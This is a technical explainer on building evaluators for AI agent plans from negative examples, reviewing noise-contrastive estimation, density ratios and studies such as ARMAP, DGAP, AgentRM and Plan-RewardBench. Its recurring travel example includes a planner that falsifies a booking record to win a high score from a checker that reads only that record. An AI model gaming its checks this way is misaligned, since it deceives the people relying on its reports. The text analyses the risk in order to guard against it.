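*Overlap*, a requirement on $p$ and $q$, means that enough negatives resemble real plans to make the discriminator compare the two in detail. *Coverage*, a requirement on $u$, means that the real and generated training plans together include the kinds of plan the planner will propose.

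The travel company could easily meet one requirement and miss the other. If its generator copies past bookings and changes a fare or a departure time, the negatives overlap closely with the real plans. But none of them falsifies the booking record (kind D), so the training plans don't cover a planner that does. If the generator instead sends random commands to the booking system, some will overwrite the record, and the negatives will include plan D. Nearly all the others will be gibberish, though, and a discriminator can reject those by checking that an itinerary has a date and a destination. It may then score the missed connection (C) as high as the valid, cheap trip (A).

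A small gap in coverage can cause a large error. An evaluator might be right about every plan except plan D, which makes up one in 10,000 of its training plans, so its error rate in training is 0.01%. If plan D makes up a fifth of the planner's proposals, the error rate in use is 20%, which is 2,000 times higher. This factor is the probability of plan D under the planner divided by its probability in the training set. The largest such ratio over all plans limits how many times higher the error rate can be in use than in training. If the planner proposes a plan that the training set can never contain, there is no limit.

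### The formal condition, and a plan of 400 steps

Gutmann and Hyvärinen's condition for noise-contrastive estimation is that $q$ be positive wherever $p$ is. This is too weak to be much use in practice, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, and so meets the condition even if it writes almost nothing but gibberish. Their theorem holds in the limit of unlimited data, where even the rarest negatives eventually appear, and it doesn't cover $u$.

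A simple example shows how far the condition is from being enough. Each plan has 400 independent steps, each with a waiting time before the agent's next click. The waiting times, measured from the human average, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in real plans and 0.5 in generated plans. The waiting times don't affect how good a plan is.

For a single step with waiting time $z$, the logarithm of the density ratio is $0.125 - 0.5z$. Its average over real plans is 0.125. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from $p$ to $q$, and its unit, when the logarithm is natural, is the *nat*. The best classifier guesses "generated" whenever $z$ exceeds 0.25, and it is right 60% of the time. Because the steps are independent, their log-ratios add up over the whole plan:

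$$\log\frac{p(h)}{q(h)} = \sum_{i=1}^{400}\left(0.125 - 0.5\,z_i\right) = 50 - 0.5\sum_{i=1}^{400} z_i.$$

| Steps in the plan | KL divergence (nats) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 79% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 99.4% |
| 400 | 50 | 99.99997% |

The total averages 50 for real plans and −50 for generated plans, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. A classifier that uses only the average waiting time therefore misclassifies about one in 3.5 million plans.

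If the plans also differ in quality, as they did with the company's first generator, plan A adds 0.69 to the log-odds and plan C subtracts 2.08. Learning this would barely reduce the discriminator's loss, because the waiting times alone bring the loss on a typical real plan down to about $2 \times 10^{-22}$.

Even the ideal discriminator, which includes both numbers, would be a poor evaluator. Plan A scores 2.77 more than plan C on average, but because of the waiting times, the difference between the scores of any two plans from the same source has a standard deviation of about 14. The discriminator therefore ranks the valid trip above the missed connection only 58% of the time.

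If the generator reproduced the human waiting times exactly, the 400 terms would cancel and the ideal discriminator would rank plan A above plan C every time. Negatives therefore need to differ from the real plans only in what affects quality. A developer who compares only single steps will miss the problem, because a mismatch that is hard to see in one step becomes obvious over 400.

### The density chasm

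*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls such a gap between two distributions a *density chasm*. In its experiments, classifiers usually estimated the density ratio well when the KL divergence was below about 20 nats, but often very badly when it was larger. The plans in the example reach 20 nats at 160 steps.

Their simplest demonstration used two normal distributions centred on zero, one a million times narrower than the other. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was far from the truth. Neither a wrong model nor a poor optimiser caused the error, because the classifier had the correct form and a single parameter, and the researchers searched a grid for its best value. Increasing the number of samples exponentially reduced the error only linearly. The KL divergence between the two distributions was only about 13 nats, so 20 nats is a rough guide and not a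 safe limit.

The waiting-time example helps explain the failure. In a training set of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated plans, the chance that even one plan falls on the wrong side of the boundary is about 0.6%. If none does, the classifier's accuracy on the training set is perfect, but the data put no upper limit on its scores, because doubling all the log-odds lowers the loss on every plan each time.

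Rhodes and colleagues split the problem into easier pieces. They construct a series of intermediate distributions that lead from the real data, $p_0 = p$, to the noise, $p_m = q$, and write the density ratio as a product:

$$\frac{p_0(h)}{p_m(h)} = \frac{p_0(h)}{p_1(h)} \cdot \frac{p_1(h)}{p_2(h)} \cdots \frac{p_{m-1}(h)}{p_m(h)}$$

A classifier estimates each factor from samples of two neighbouring distributions. Each intermediate sample is a blend of a real sample and a noise sample, paired at random. For continuous data, the blend is a weighted sum, with the weight gradually moving from one sample to the other. For discrete data, it takes some components from the noise sample and the rest from the real one. Replacing 20 steps at a time in the 400-step plans would give 20 classification problems of 2.5 nats each. The best possible accuracy on each would be 87%, so a classifier would make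 enough mistakes for the data to determine its scores.

On the two normal distributions, this telescoping method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. On a problem with up to 320 dimensions, single classifiers became severely inaccurate above 20 nats, while telescoping remained accurate up to 80 nats.

Rhodes and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to compare telescoping with using a better generator. They fitted three noise distributions to the images and used each to train a model of the data, either with one classifier or with telescoping. The figures are estimates of how many bits per pixel each model needs to describe the images, so lower is better.

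| Noise distribution | Noise alone | Single classifier | Telescoping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.35 |
| Gaussian copula (also matches each pixel's own distribution) | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| Neural network | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

With the simplest noise, the single classifier did not improve on the noise distribution, but telescoping improved on it greatly. With the neural network, the two methods were almost equal. A developer with a good generator may therefore have little need for telescoping.

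When the method is applied to plans, a spliced plan might combine a flight to Lisbon with a hotel in Oslo, and the classifiers could learn to detect incoherence instead of differences between people's plans and the generator's. Another possible problem is that each classifier trains on only two neighbouring distributions, but the final score uses every classifier on the same plan. Rhodes and colleagues found that this caused no trouble in their experiments, though they call for further analysis.

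### Close, but perfectly separable

Samples that look realistic can still be easy to tell from real data. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained an image generator for 1, 10 and 25 passes over its data. They then froze each version and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero in all three cases, even though the last version's images were very good. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 training steps.

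They explain this with a theorem about continuous data. Many kinds of data occupy only a thin part of the space they lie in, much as a sheet of paper occupies almost none of a room's volume. Two sheets placed at random in a room either miss each other or cross along a line, which has no area, so a point picked at random from one sheet almost never lies on the other. The theorem assumes that the real and generated data lie on two such surfaces, that the surfaces do not line up exactly, and that neither distribution concentrates on a part of its surface with zero area. Under these assumptions, some discriminator outputs 1 on essentially all real data and 0 on essentially all generated data, and is constant near almost every point on either surface. In a simpler version of the theorem, the same conclusion holds when the two sets of data are a positive distance apart.

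The KL divergence here is infinite in both directions, no matter how close the surfaces are. This kind of discriminator is useless for choosing among generated plans because it gives them all a score of 0. The gradient of the score also gives a planner no direction for improving a plan.

The theorem fits robot trajectories and camera images better than plans written as text, because text is discrete and a language model normally gives every possible text a positive probability. But a related problem arises in any finite training set. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) shows that, with probability 1, a set of real samples and a set of generated samples have no member in common, even if their distributions are identical. This result is also about continuous data, but two sets of long written plans will rarely share a plan either. A discriminator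 with enough capacity can then memorise which plans belong to which set.

Adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs makes the two distributions overlap. According to *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023), the noisy distributions almost coincide if the original surfaces are close together, so the discriminator provides smooth, useful gradients. In the 400-step example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every waiting time would reduce the divergence from 50 nats to 1.9. But noise hides relevant details as well as irrelevant ones, so adding it to the connection times would make missed connections harder to detect.

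### The most efficient negatives

A common choice of noise is a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the data. Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2022) proved in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* that this can fail badly even on simple data. In their example, the coordinates are independent, and each has a density proportional to $\exp(-z^4/\sigma^4)$, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A single coordinate looks much like a normal variable, with an overlap of 0.99 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The overlaps of independent coordinates multiply, giving about 0.02 at 400 coordinates, so the best classifier is right at least 98% of the time.

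As the number of dimensions grows in this example, the noise-contrastive loss becomes exponentially flat around the correct answer, and the squared error of the estimate grows exponentially for a fixed large sample size. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) describes a way to overcome flat losses in a class of simple models by normalising the gradient and replacing the logistic loss with an exponential one. Lee and colleagues point out that a better optimiser cannot remove the statistical error, which comes from the noise-contrastive loss itself.

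The theorem covers only one constructed distribution with sufficiently many dimensions, so it does not show that normal noise is a poor choice in general. The upper bound on the curvature of the loss is proportional to $d \times 0.991^{d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and this expression rises until $d$ is about 220.

*Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (Singh, Tu and Sindhwani, 2023) shows that negatives with the same distribution as the real data are a good choice, though not necessarily the ideal one, for the ranking loss when training subtracts $\log q$. With large samples and $K$ negatives per real example, the variance of the estimate is $1 + 1/K$ times that of maximum likelihood, so one negative doubles the variance and ten increase it by 10%. The subtraction is essential because an ordinary discriminator learns to give every plan the same score when the negatives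 match the data.

Exact copies are still not the most efficient choice in general. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen, 2022) looks for the noise that minimizes the squared error in the estimated parameters for a fixed total number of real and noise samples. For a normal distribution with unknown variance, and equal numbers of data and noise samples, the best normal noise had 3.84 times the variance of the data.

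When the noise can take any shape, they derived the best one in two limiting cases, in which the noise is almost identical to the data or noise makes up nearly all of the samples. In both, the optimal density is

$$q(h) \propto p(h)\,\lVert g(h) \rVert,$$

where $g(h)$ measures how strongly the log-probability of $h$ changes with the model's parameters, and the norm gives more weight to parameters that are hard to estimate. The best noise thus follows the data but is densest where a sample says most about the parameters. For a normal distribution with variance $\theta$, this means multiplying the data density by $|z^2 - \theta|$. No noise falls exactly one standard deviation from the mean, where a small change in the variance leaves the density unchanged.

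For the opposite limit, in which nearly all samples are data, Chehab and colleagues conjecture that all the noise should sit on a small set of points. When the mean is the unknown, for example, the points are $\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations on either side of it. Such noise violates the condition that $q$ be positive wherever $p$ is, and they interpret it as an approximation to what to do with very few noise samples. Their numerical examples are all normal distributions with a single unknown parameter. A follow-up, *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), found that the formula from the noise-dominated limit remained useful at every proportion of noise to data that it tested.

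These results suggest starting with generated plans that resemble the real ones, then adding more of those that are most informative about the plan evaluator's parameters. Chehab and colleagues minimise the error in estimating $p$, so their results do not show which negatives lead to the best ranking by quality.

### Scoring a robot's actions

Researchers tested evaluators trained in this way early on in robot control. *Behavioural cloning* trains a robot to copy actions demonstrated by a person or a script, usually with a network that outputs an action directly. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) instead trained a network to give each possible action an energy, and the robot searches for the action with the lowest energy. This helps when there are several good actions. If some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network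 that predicts the average action will steer into it, whereas an energy function can give both routes low energy.

Florence and colleagues trained the network with the ranking loss but left out the $\log q$ term. They generated the negatives for each demonstrated action within fixed limits.

In an artificial task with 2,000 demonstrations, a particle had to head for one target and then another. The energy-based policies reached a 95% success rate in up to 16 dimensions, while ordinary regression did so in up to 8. In simulated block pushing from camera images, the energy-based policies succeeded in every trial, regression in 87%, and a network that outputs a mixture of distributions in 10%. With 50 human demonstrations of sweeping particles into a target zone, the best energy-based version scored 82.6 and the best regression version 75.6. The energy-based policy beat regression on four of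 seven tasks from D4RL, a benchmark with human demonstrations, and lost on the other three.

Later groups found the method unstable, and Singh and colleagues identified two reasons. One is that, without the $\log q$ term, the loss leads to the density ratio instead of $\log p$ unless the negatives are spread evenly over all permitted actions. In their example, the demonstrated actions come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and the negatives from one with mean 0, both with variance 1. The logarithm of the density ratio at an action $z$ is then $z - \frac{1}{2}$, which increases without limit as $z$ grows. An action of 5 scores 4.5 and an action of 1 scores 0.5, although the demonstrations cluster around 1 and almost never reach 5. A search for the highest score would run to the edge of the permitted range, where neither distribution has provided any training examples, even though the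 two distributions overlap well, with a KL divergence of only half a nat.

The other reason is that evenly spread negatives work poorly in many dimensions. In one dimension, if the correct action is near the middle of the range, a fifth of the negatives fall within a tenth of the range on either side of it. In 16 dimensions, fewer than one in a hundred billion are that close in every coordinate. The network can then easily distinguish the demonstrated action from the negatives, so the gradient almost disappears before the energies are accurate. Singh and colleagues call this *posterior collapse*.

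To avoid it, they train a second model to produce the negatives. Each training round goes through the following steps:

1. Fit the sampler, a fairly small generative model whose probabilities a program can compute, to the demonstrated actions.
2. Draw $K$ negatives from the sampler for each demonstrated action.
3. Update the evaluator with the ranking loss, including the $\log q$ term.

The sampler's training does not use the evaluator's scores. In theory, the evaluator converges to the correct probabilities with any sampler that meets mild conditions, so the sampler is trained to make learning practical. The loss gives a rough check on the sampler. With 15 negatives, random guessing gives a loss of $\log 16$, or about 2.77. If the loss stays near zero, the negatives are too easy. If it settles near 2.77, the sampler and the evaluator both match the data.

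Singh and colleagues compared the methods with similar parameter counts and similar computation per action. In a path-planning task, their method had the lowest collision rate and cost, ahead of diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. The original energy-based method had clearly more collisions than the others. In a harder block-pushing task, they used a version that also trains the evaluator on data with different amounts of added noise, much as telescoping uses intermediate distributions. This version pushed the blocks onto more of the goal area than any competing method.

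Evenly spread negatives cover every action the robot's search can reach, at least when actions have few dimensions, but they overlap poorly with the demonstrations. Negatives from a learned sampler overlap better but leave unusual actions uncovered. Singh and colleagues reduce the risk from this gap by starting the search at one of the sampler's own actions and limiting the number of steps it takes from there, which keeps $u$ close to $q$.

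A developer could also mix the two kinds of negative. If half come from the learned sampler and half are evenly spread, every action is at least half as probable under the mixture as under the sampler alone. The KL divergence from the demonstrations to the negatives therefore rises by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, so adding the evenly spread negatives reduces the overlap only slightly. Evenly spread samples can fill a range of two or three dimensions but not the space of 400-step plans, so for long plans the developer has to know which unusual ones to include.

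### Moving the real plans closer to the agent

These remedies all change the negatives or the training method, not the real plans. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano proposes that the human demonstrator should also adapt, because an agent may be unable to imitate how a person does a task even if it could do the task another way. He considers this a particular problem when producing good work is much harder than recognising it. If all the agent's attempts are easy to tell from a person's, an almost perfect discriminator gives them nearly the same score, so the agent learns little from it. Christiano does not say this outright, but it follows from Arjovsky and Bottou's analysis.

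His scheme has a person, an agent and a discriminator that classifies work as the person's or the agent's. The agent tries to make its work pass for the person's. The person tries to do the reverse, but must always complete the task. If this works, the remaining differences between their work are mostly those between success and failure, which the agent can remove only by succeeding.

In the waiting-time example, the employees would slow down towards the agent's pace. If this reduced the difference per step from 0.5 to 0.1 standard deviations, the divergence would fall from 50 nats to 2. It would be simpler to have employees book through the same interface as the agent, so that both leave the same kind of record.

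The scheme can teach the agent only tasks that the agent and the person can both do in ways the discriminator cannot tell apart. This "intersection" of their abilities may be much smaller than either set. If the person can move only by walking and the agent only by crawling, the scheme cannot teach the agent to move.

The essay also outlines a version that addresses coverage. The agent usually works on its own, but the system occasionally pauses before carrying out an action. The person then decides what to do without seeing the agent's choice, and the discriminator must identify which of the two actions was the agent's. The negatives are the agent's actual proposals, so $q$ and $u$ are the same for pauses that occur at random. A plan that the agent proposes once in a million decisions would still hardly ever come up. Christiano suggests triggering some pauses when another system detects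 a possible error, and expects a sufficiently capable discriminator to recognise a catastrophic action as the agent's because a person would be very unlikely to choose it. For plan D, this relies on the discriminator's understanding of what a falsified record means, since it may never have trained on one.

The essay reports no experiments. It assumes that the discriminator can learn to tell success from failure and that the three participants reach a stable outcome. The person must also be able to understand how the discriminator identifies their work, which Christiano suggests might require a transparent discriminator or one that explains its judgments.

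## Ways to generate negative plans, and how well they work

Each training recipe described here relies on a practical reason for believing that certain plans are bad, and that reason determines what the evaluator learns. Developers who train evaluators for agents rarely work with density ratios directly, and none of these recipes subtracts $\log q$ from the score. The generator stays fixed in every recipe while the evaluator trains.

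### Recordings that no longer fit the task

The easiest negative examples to produce are made from recordings of successful work and need no generator. A developer can pair a recording with the wrong instruction, play it backwards, or cut it off before the end. For example, a recording of a robot putting a cup on a shelf is a failure if the instruction is "open the drawer". The recording shows the robot taking the cup down if it is played backwards, and ends with the cup still in the gripper if it is cut short.

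Each of these edits can fail to produce a negative example. Wiping a table looks much the same in reverse, a recording cut just after the cup touches the shelf still shows a success, and a swapped instruction may call for the same behaviour as the original.

Wrong instructions also teach less than one might expect. If each instruction $x$ is paired with a plan drawn at random from all the records, the negatives follow $p(h)$, the frequency of the plan across all instructions. The ideal log-odds are then

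$$\log\frac{p(h \mid x)}{p(h)}.$$

Suppose half of the travel company's requests are for Lisbon and half for London, with the usual mixture of 60% A (cheap and valid), 35% B (expensive) and 5% C (missed connection) for each city. Each kind of Lisbon booking is twice as common among Lisbon requests as among all requests, so A, B and C all score $\log 2$, or 0.69. The evaluator learns to check the destination but not to detect missed connections. One advantage of these negatives is that people made them, so the evaluator cannot reject them by recognising a generator's style.

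### Trajectories written to fail

ARMAP, the framework by Chen and colleagues, uses a language model to write negatives for a particular task. The model is Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and the procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads an observation of the environment and a few example tasks, then writes an instruction.
2. An agent based on the model tries to carry out the instruction.
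3. Because the agent often fails, the model rewrites the instruction to match what the agent actually did. The new instruction and the trajectory form a positive example.
4. The model reads both and produces a second trajectory. Its prompt requires this trajectory to obey the environment's rules but miss at least part of the task.

The published examples vary in quality. In one, the instruction is to buy a pair of 4-ohm, 6-watt speaker units for under $50. In the positive trajectory, the agent buys a suitable pair for $28.36. In the negative, it buys a pair for $42.66 that comes only in 10, 15 and 20 watts, and its written reasoning includes the false claim that the product meets the requirements. This is a useful hard negative because the evaluator has to check the power rating to reject it.

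A science example is much easier. The task is to focus on a jug in a greenhouse and then move it to a green box in the kitchen. In the negative example, the agent tries to connect a painting to the kitchen and then itself to a bathtub, and the second attempt returns an unknown-action error. An evaluator could reject this trajectory from the error message alone. The positive example, as printed, ends after the agent focuses on the jug but before it moves the jug.

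Chen and colleagues do not describe checking that the negatives fail. This would be easy to check for their arithmetic puzzle, the Game of 24, in which the agent must combine four numbers to make 24. For shopping and science tasks, the method depends on the language model's ability to follow the prompt.

They generated 2,436 pairs for shopping (WebShop), 4,064 for simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and 37,885 for the Game of 24. The evaluator is VILA, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, plus a layer that outputs one number. They used it with best-of-N, tree search and Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes notes on a failed attempt and tries again. One baseline samples a trajectory at random, and a greedy baseline always takes the planner's most probable output.

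| Planner | Method | Shopping | Science, seen tasks | Science, unseen tasks | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama70B | Sampling | 52.0 | 53.9 | 50.6 | 9.6 |
| Llama70B | Greedy | 50.4 | 57.2 | 55.1 | 6.0 |
| Llama70B | Reflexion | 56.5 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama70B | Best-of-N | 62.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama70B | Tree search | 66.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 24.0 |
| Phi3.8B | Sampling | 34.7 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
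| Phi3.8B | Greedy | 42.4 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Phi3.8B | Reflexion | 53.3 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Phi3.8B | Best-of-N | 52.1 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Phi3.8B | Tree search | 53.7 | 28.3 | 24.3 | 10.0 |

The small planner improved on every task with best-of-N and tree search. The large one improved a lot on shopping and arithmetic but hardly at all over its greedy baseline on science. Chen and colleagues suggest that weaker planners benefit more because they produce more poor trajectories for the evaluator to reject.

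The method also helped in two other environments. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, about 1,600 training pairs were enough for best-of-N to improve on greedy planning, raising the success rate from 30% to 45% on one set of tasks and from 18% to 30% on the other. With GPT-4o as the planner and five samples per task, the rates rose from 90% to 95% and from 82% to 84%. On AgentClinic, a test of medical decisions, best-of-N scored 44.3, compared with 14.0 for greedy planning.

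### What the ARMAP ablations show

The choice of training loss made a large difference. Chen and colleagues trained one evaluator on pairs of trajectories and another to label each trajectory separately as good or bad. With Llama70B as the planner on the seen science tasks, best-of-N scored 57.3 with the pairwise evaluator and 47.2 with the labeling one. A randomly sampled trajectory scored 53.9, so the labeling evaluator seems to have preferred worse trajectories. One likely reason is that training on separate labels requires the evaluator to get the absolute score right for every instruction, not just the ranking of trajectories.

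The amount of data mattered too. With a fifth of the training pairs, the same planner scored 52.1, and with a twenty-fifth it scored 50.6. Chen and colleagues describe the method as effective even with very little data, which is fair for the three smaller planners, since they still did better than random sampling, but Llama70B did slightly worse with the evaluator than without one. The choice of base model mattered even more. An evaluator built on a 13-billion-parameter version of VILA raised Llama70B's score to 61.2, and one built on LLaVA, another vision-language model of the same size, lowered it to 44.3.

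Another ablation changed the model that wrote the training data. The planner was always Llama8B, which scored 29.9 on the seen science tasks with greedy planning. With best-of-N planning, it scored 35.7 when Llama70B wrote the data, 34.7 with Phi3.8B, 33.7 with Mistral7B and 32.2 with Llama8B. Using the planner's own model to generate the data gave the smallest improvement. The differences between generators are only a few points, and they can't be attributed to the negatives alone because each model also wrote the instructions and the positive trajectories.

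The trained evaluator worked better than prompting a large model for scores. When Llama70B judged trajectories from a prompt with two examples, Phi3.8B scored 16.0 with best-of-N and 26.5 with tree search. With the trained evaluator, which is about a twentieth of Llama70B's size, Phi3.8B scored 20.0 and 28.3.

A developer can also change the goal after training by adjusting the evaluator's score. Chen and colleagues subtracted the product's price from the score on the shopping task. With tree search and Llama70B, the average price fell from 97.9 to 69.0 dollars, and the task score fell from 66.8 to 62.4. The travel company could likewise subtract the fare, but it would have to weight the fare carefully because the evaluator's units are arbitrary.

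The remaining errors often involve instructions with several conditions. In one case the evaluator checked a product's price and size but missed the request's mention of fluoride. In another it ranked a blackout shade of the right colour above one of the right size. It also failed to identify which of several animals had the shortest life span, because it lacked the necessary knowledge.

### Steps scored by their likeness to an expert's

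ARMAP's evaluator learns from complete trajectories, so its training does not mark which action caused a failure. Qian, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminator-Guided Embodied Planning for LLM Agent*, describe a system called DGAP that scores each action before the agent carries it out. They call the evaluator a discriminator, but it learns to predict a number from 0 to 10 instead of an origin label. For ScienceWorld, its training data came from three sources:

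- About 45,000 actions from expert demonstrations received a score of 10.
- About 45,000 mismatches received a score of 0. Each paired a situation with the least related action in the demonstrations, with both the verb and the object changed.
- About 400,000 actions from a generator received scores in between. The generator was FLAN-T5-large, a language model that the researchers had first trained to copy the expert.

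A separate model converts each generated action and the expert's action into vectors. The generated action's label is ten times the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so it is 10 when they point in the same direction. Some generated situations have no expert action. In those, the generator's first suggestion is labeled 10, and the labels of its other suggestions depend on their similarity to the first.

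With these labels, a high-scoring action can be bad and a low-scoring one can be good. In one published example, the expert's next action is to go to the hallway, and the generated action "look at hallway" has a label of 9.03, though it doesn't move the agent. In the travel example, booking the 18:10 flight might score nearly 10 because its description is so similar to that of the expert's 08:10 booking, even though the later flight misses the meeting. An equally good journey from another airport would score lower because its description shares fewer words with the expert's.

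The evaluator is RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the label. The ideal output for a given input is therefore the average label, so the generator's probabilities do not enter the score as they do in a density ratio. The evaluator's input contains only the task, up to ten earlier actions and the proposed action, so it would have no record that a payment had failed.

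In use, a planner based on GPT-4 or Llama3-70B sees its earlier actions together with their scores and is told to obtain high scores. If a proposed action scores below a threshold, 5 in ScienceWorld and 6 in VirtualHome, the planner has to propose another. Qian and colleagues relate this procedure to an optimisation that maximises the score while staying close to the original planner. Its solution is

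$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(R(s,a)/\beta\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{LLM}}$ is the original planner, $R$ is the total score and $\beta$ controls how close the new planner stays to the old one. They prove that the new planner is at least as good as the original. However, "good" here means a high total score from the evaluator, so the theorem provides no protection if the evaluator is wrong. The actual system also relies on prompting, which need not reach the optimum.

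Qian and colleagues compared DGAP mainly with SwiftSage, a system that combines a small imitation model with a large language model. On 30 kinds of science task, DGAP averaged 85.9 and SwiftSage 84.7 with GPT-4. With Llama3-70B, DGAP averaged 83.0 and SwiftSage 76.4. Most of that gap came from the long tasks, where DGAP scored 78.5 and SwiftSage 62.3. DGAP used about half as many demonstrations as SwiftSage.

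In VirtualHome, which simulates household activities, DGAP with GPT-4 completed 88.0% of familiar tasks, 62.7% of tasks in new scenes and 72.2% of new kinds of task. The best competing methods reached 82.3%, 53.3% and 52.3%. The systems also differ in their prompts and planning methods, so these results don't show how much the generated examples contributed.

### Steps scored by what happens afterwards

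A developer with a simulator can avoid deciding in advance which plans are bad. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, label a step by continuing from it many times and recording how well the attempts end. They first trained Llama-3-8B on a quarter of the available expert trajectories so that it could complete some tasks. This agent then explored each remaining task by building a search tree, in which every node is a partly completed trajectory:

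1. The search picks a node that has led to good results or that it has rarely visited.
2. The agent proposes several next actions from there.
3. For each action, the agent completes the task several times, and the environment scores the final results.
4. The average result becomes the value of the new node and updates the values of all the nodes before it.

The evaluator learns to predict these values by minimising the squared error over nodes with enough visits. If the travel agent reserves a connection with only 20 minutes between flights, most continuations will end with a missed meeting, so the step receives a low value and serves as a negative example without anyone having to write one.

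Besides the quality of the step, the values still depend on the agent that continues from it and the program that scores the final result. An 8-billion-parameter model may fail even after an excellent first step. If the scoring program only reads the company's booking record, falsifying the record (plan D) will receive the highest value, so outcome labels help with plan D only if something checks with the airline.

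Xia and colleagues trained the evaluator on three tasks and tested it on those and six others. With an untuned Llama-3-8B planner, the average score was 52.7 for greedy planning, 61.5 for best-of-5 with the evaluator, and 63.3 for beam search, which repeatedly keeps the five best partial trajectories and tries five next actions from each. An evaluator that derived its step scores from final results alone averaged 54.7 with best-of-5. Using an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to choose among the candidates gave an average of 52.1, slightly below greedy planning.

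The same evaluator also helped planners that had not produced its training data. Llama-3-70B's average score rose from 62.4 to 74.9, and Llama-3.2-1B's rose from 16.3 to 19.2. Qwen2.5-14B's overall average also improved, but its score on a tool-use task fell from 80.0 to 48.3. A higher average can therefore hide a serious gap in coverage for a particular planner and task.

The contrast with ARMAP is largest in ScienceWorld. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama planner, Xia and colleagues' evaluator raised the score from 51.1 to 78.8 with five candidates, whereas ARMAP's best-of-N hardly improved on greedy planning. This suggests that outcome labels may be more informative than failures written by a language model, but the Llama versions, test tasks and evaluator sizes also differed, so the comparison isn't controlled. Unlike ARMAP, Xia and colleagues' method also needs an environment that can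 score every attempt.

### Hard negatives as a test of existing evaluators

Negatives can test an evaluator as well as train one. Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, contains 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair have the same task and tools, and the evaluator must identify the better one. Of these pairs, 484 cover complex planning, 361 cover recovering from errors, 275 cover requests for which the tools are irrelevant or unavailable, and 51 cover refusing unsafe requests.

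The bad trajectories include natural failures and rule-based edits, such as dropping a budget limit, swapping two constraints or repeating a failed tool call unchanged. Others are minimal edits, in which a language model adds one fault to the user-facing text of a top-scoring trajectory and leaves the recorded tool calls and results as they were. For example, an edited trajectory for a trip might still contain the correct search results but recommend a flight that ignores the user's latest change of date.

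The evidence that these negatives are bad is stronger than the evidence for ARMAP's. After the scoring by three language models described earlier, a further review examines disagreements, and another model directly compares the two members of each pair. Wang and colleagues discard pairs that remain ambiguous or fail this comparison.

The 21 evaluators tested were either reward models that score each trajectory separately or language models that read both trajectories and chose one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of them. The last column is an average over seven groups of pairs, four of which concern planning.

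| Evaluator | Hard planning, several user turns | Error recovery | Unsafe requests | Irrelevant or missing tools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 47.5 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
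| Llama-3.2-8B | 36.2 | 51.6 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50.7 |

Even the best evaluator was wrong on about three pairs in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. No evaluator did best on everything. GPT-5 was the most accurate on unsafe requests but no better than guessing on the hardest planning pairs. There are only 73 of those pairs, so a score within about 11 points of 50% could be due to chance. Newer models have since been released, and the results may not hold for them.

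Wang and colleagues found several recurring errors:

- When a user changed a request midway, weak evaluators often preferred the agent that completed the original request.
- Evaluators rewarded unnecessary tool calls over a correct direct answer.
- They gave credit for any attempt to recover from an error, including repetition of the same failed call.
- They preferred an agent that declined an unsafe request because it lacked the tools to one that declined because the request was unsafe.
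- They overlooked a final safety violation after a long series of helpful steps.

Accuracy also fell on very long inputs. Above 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), several evaluators did worse than guessing. Accuracy fell most sharply for models that read both trajectories together, probably because their input is twice as long.

An evaluator with 70% accuracy can still be useful. Wang and colleagues generated four trajectories per task on BFCL, a separate tool-use benchmark. Choosing at random scored 49.3, choosing with Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, and always choosing the best of the four would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement over random choice.

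### When the evaluator learns the generator's style

An evaluator can do well in training by recognising the generator's writing style, without detecting the flaws in its plans. This is a form of *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the training labels but is irrelevant to the task.

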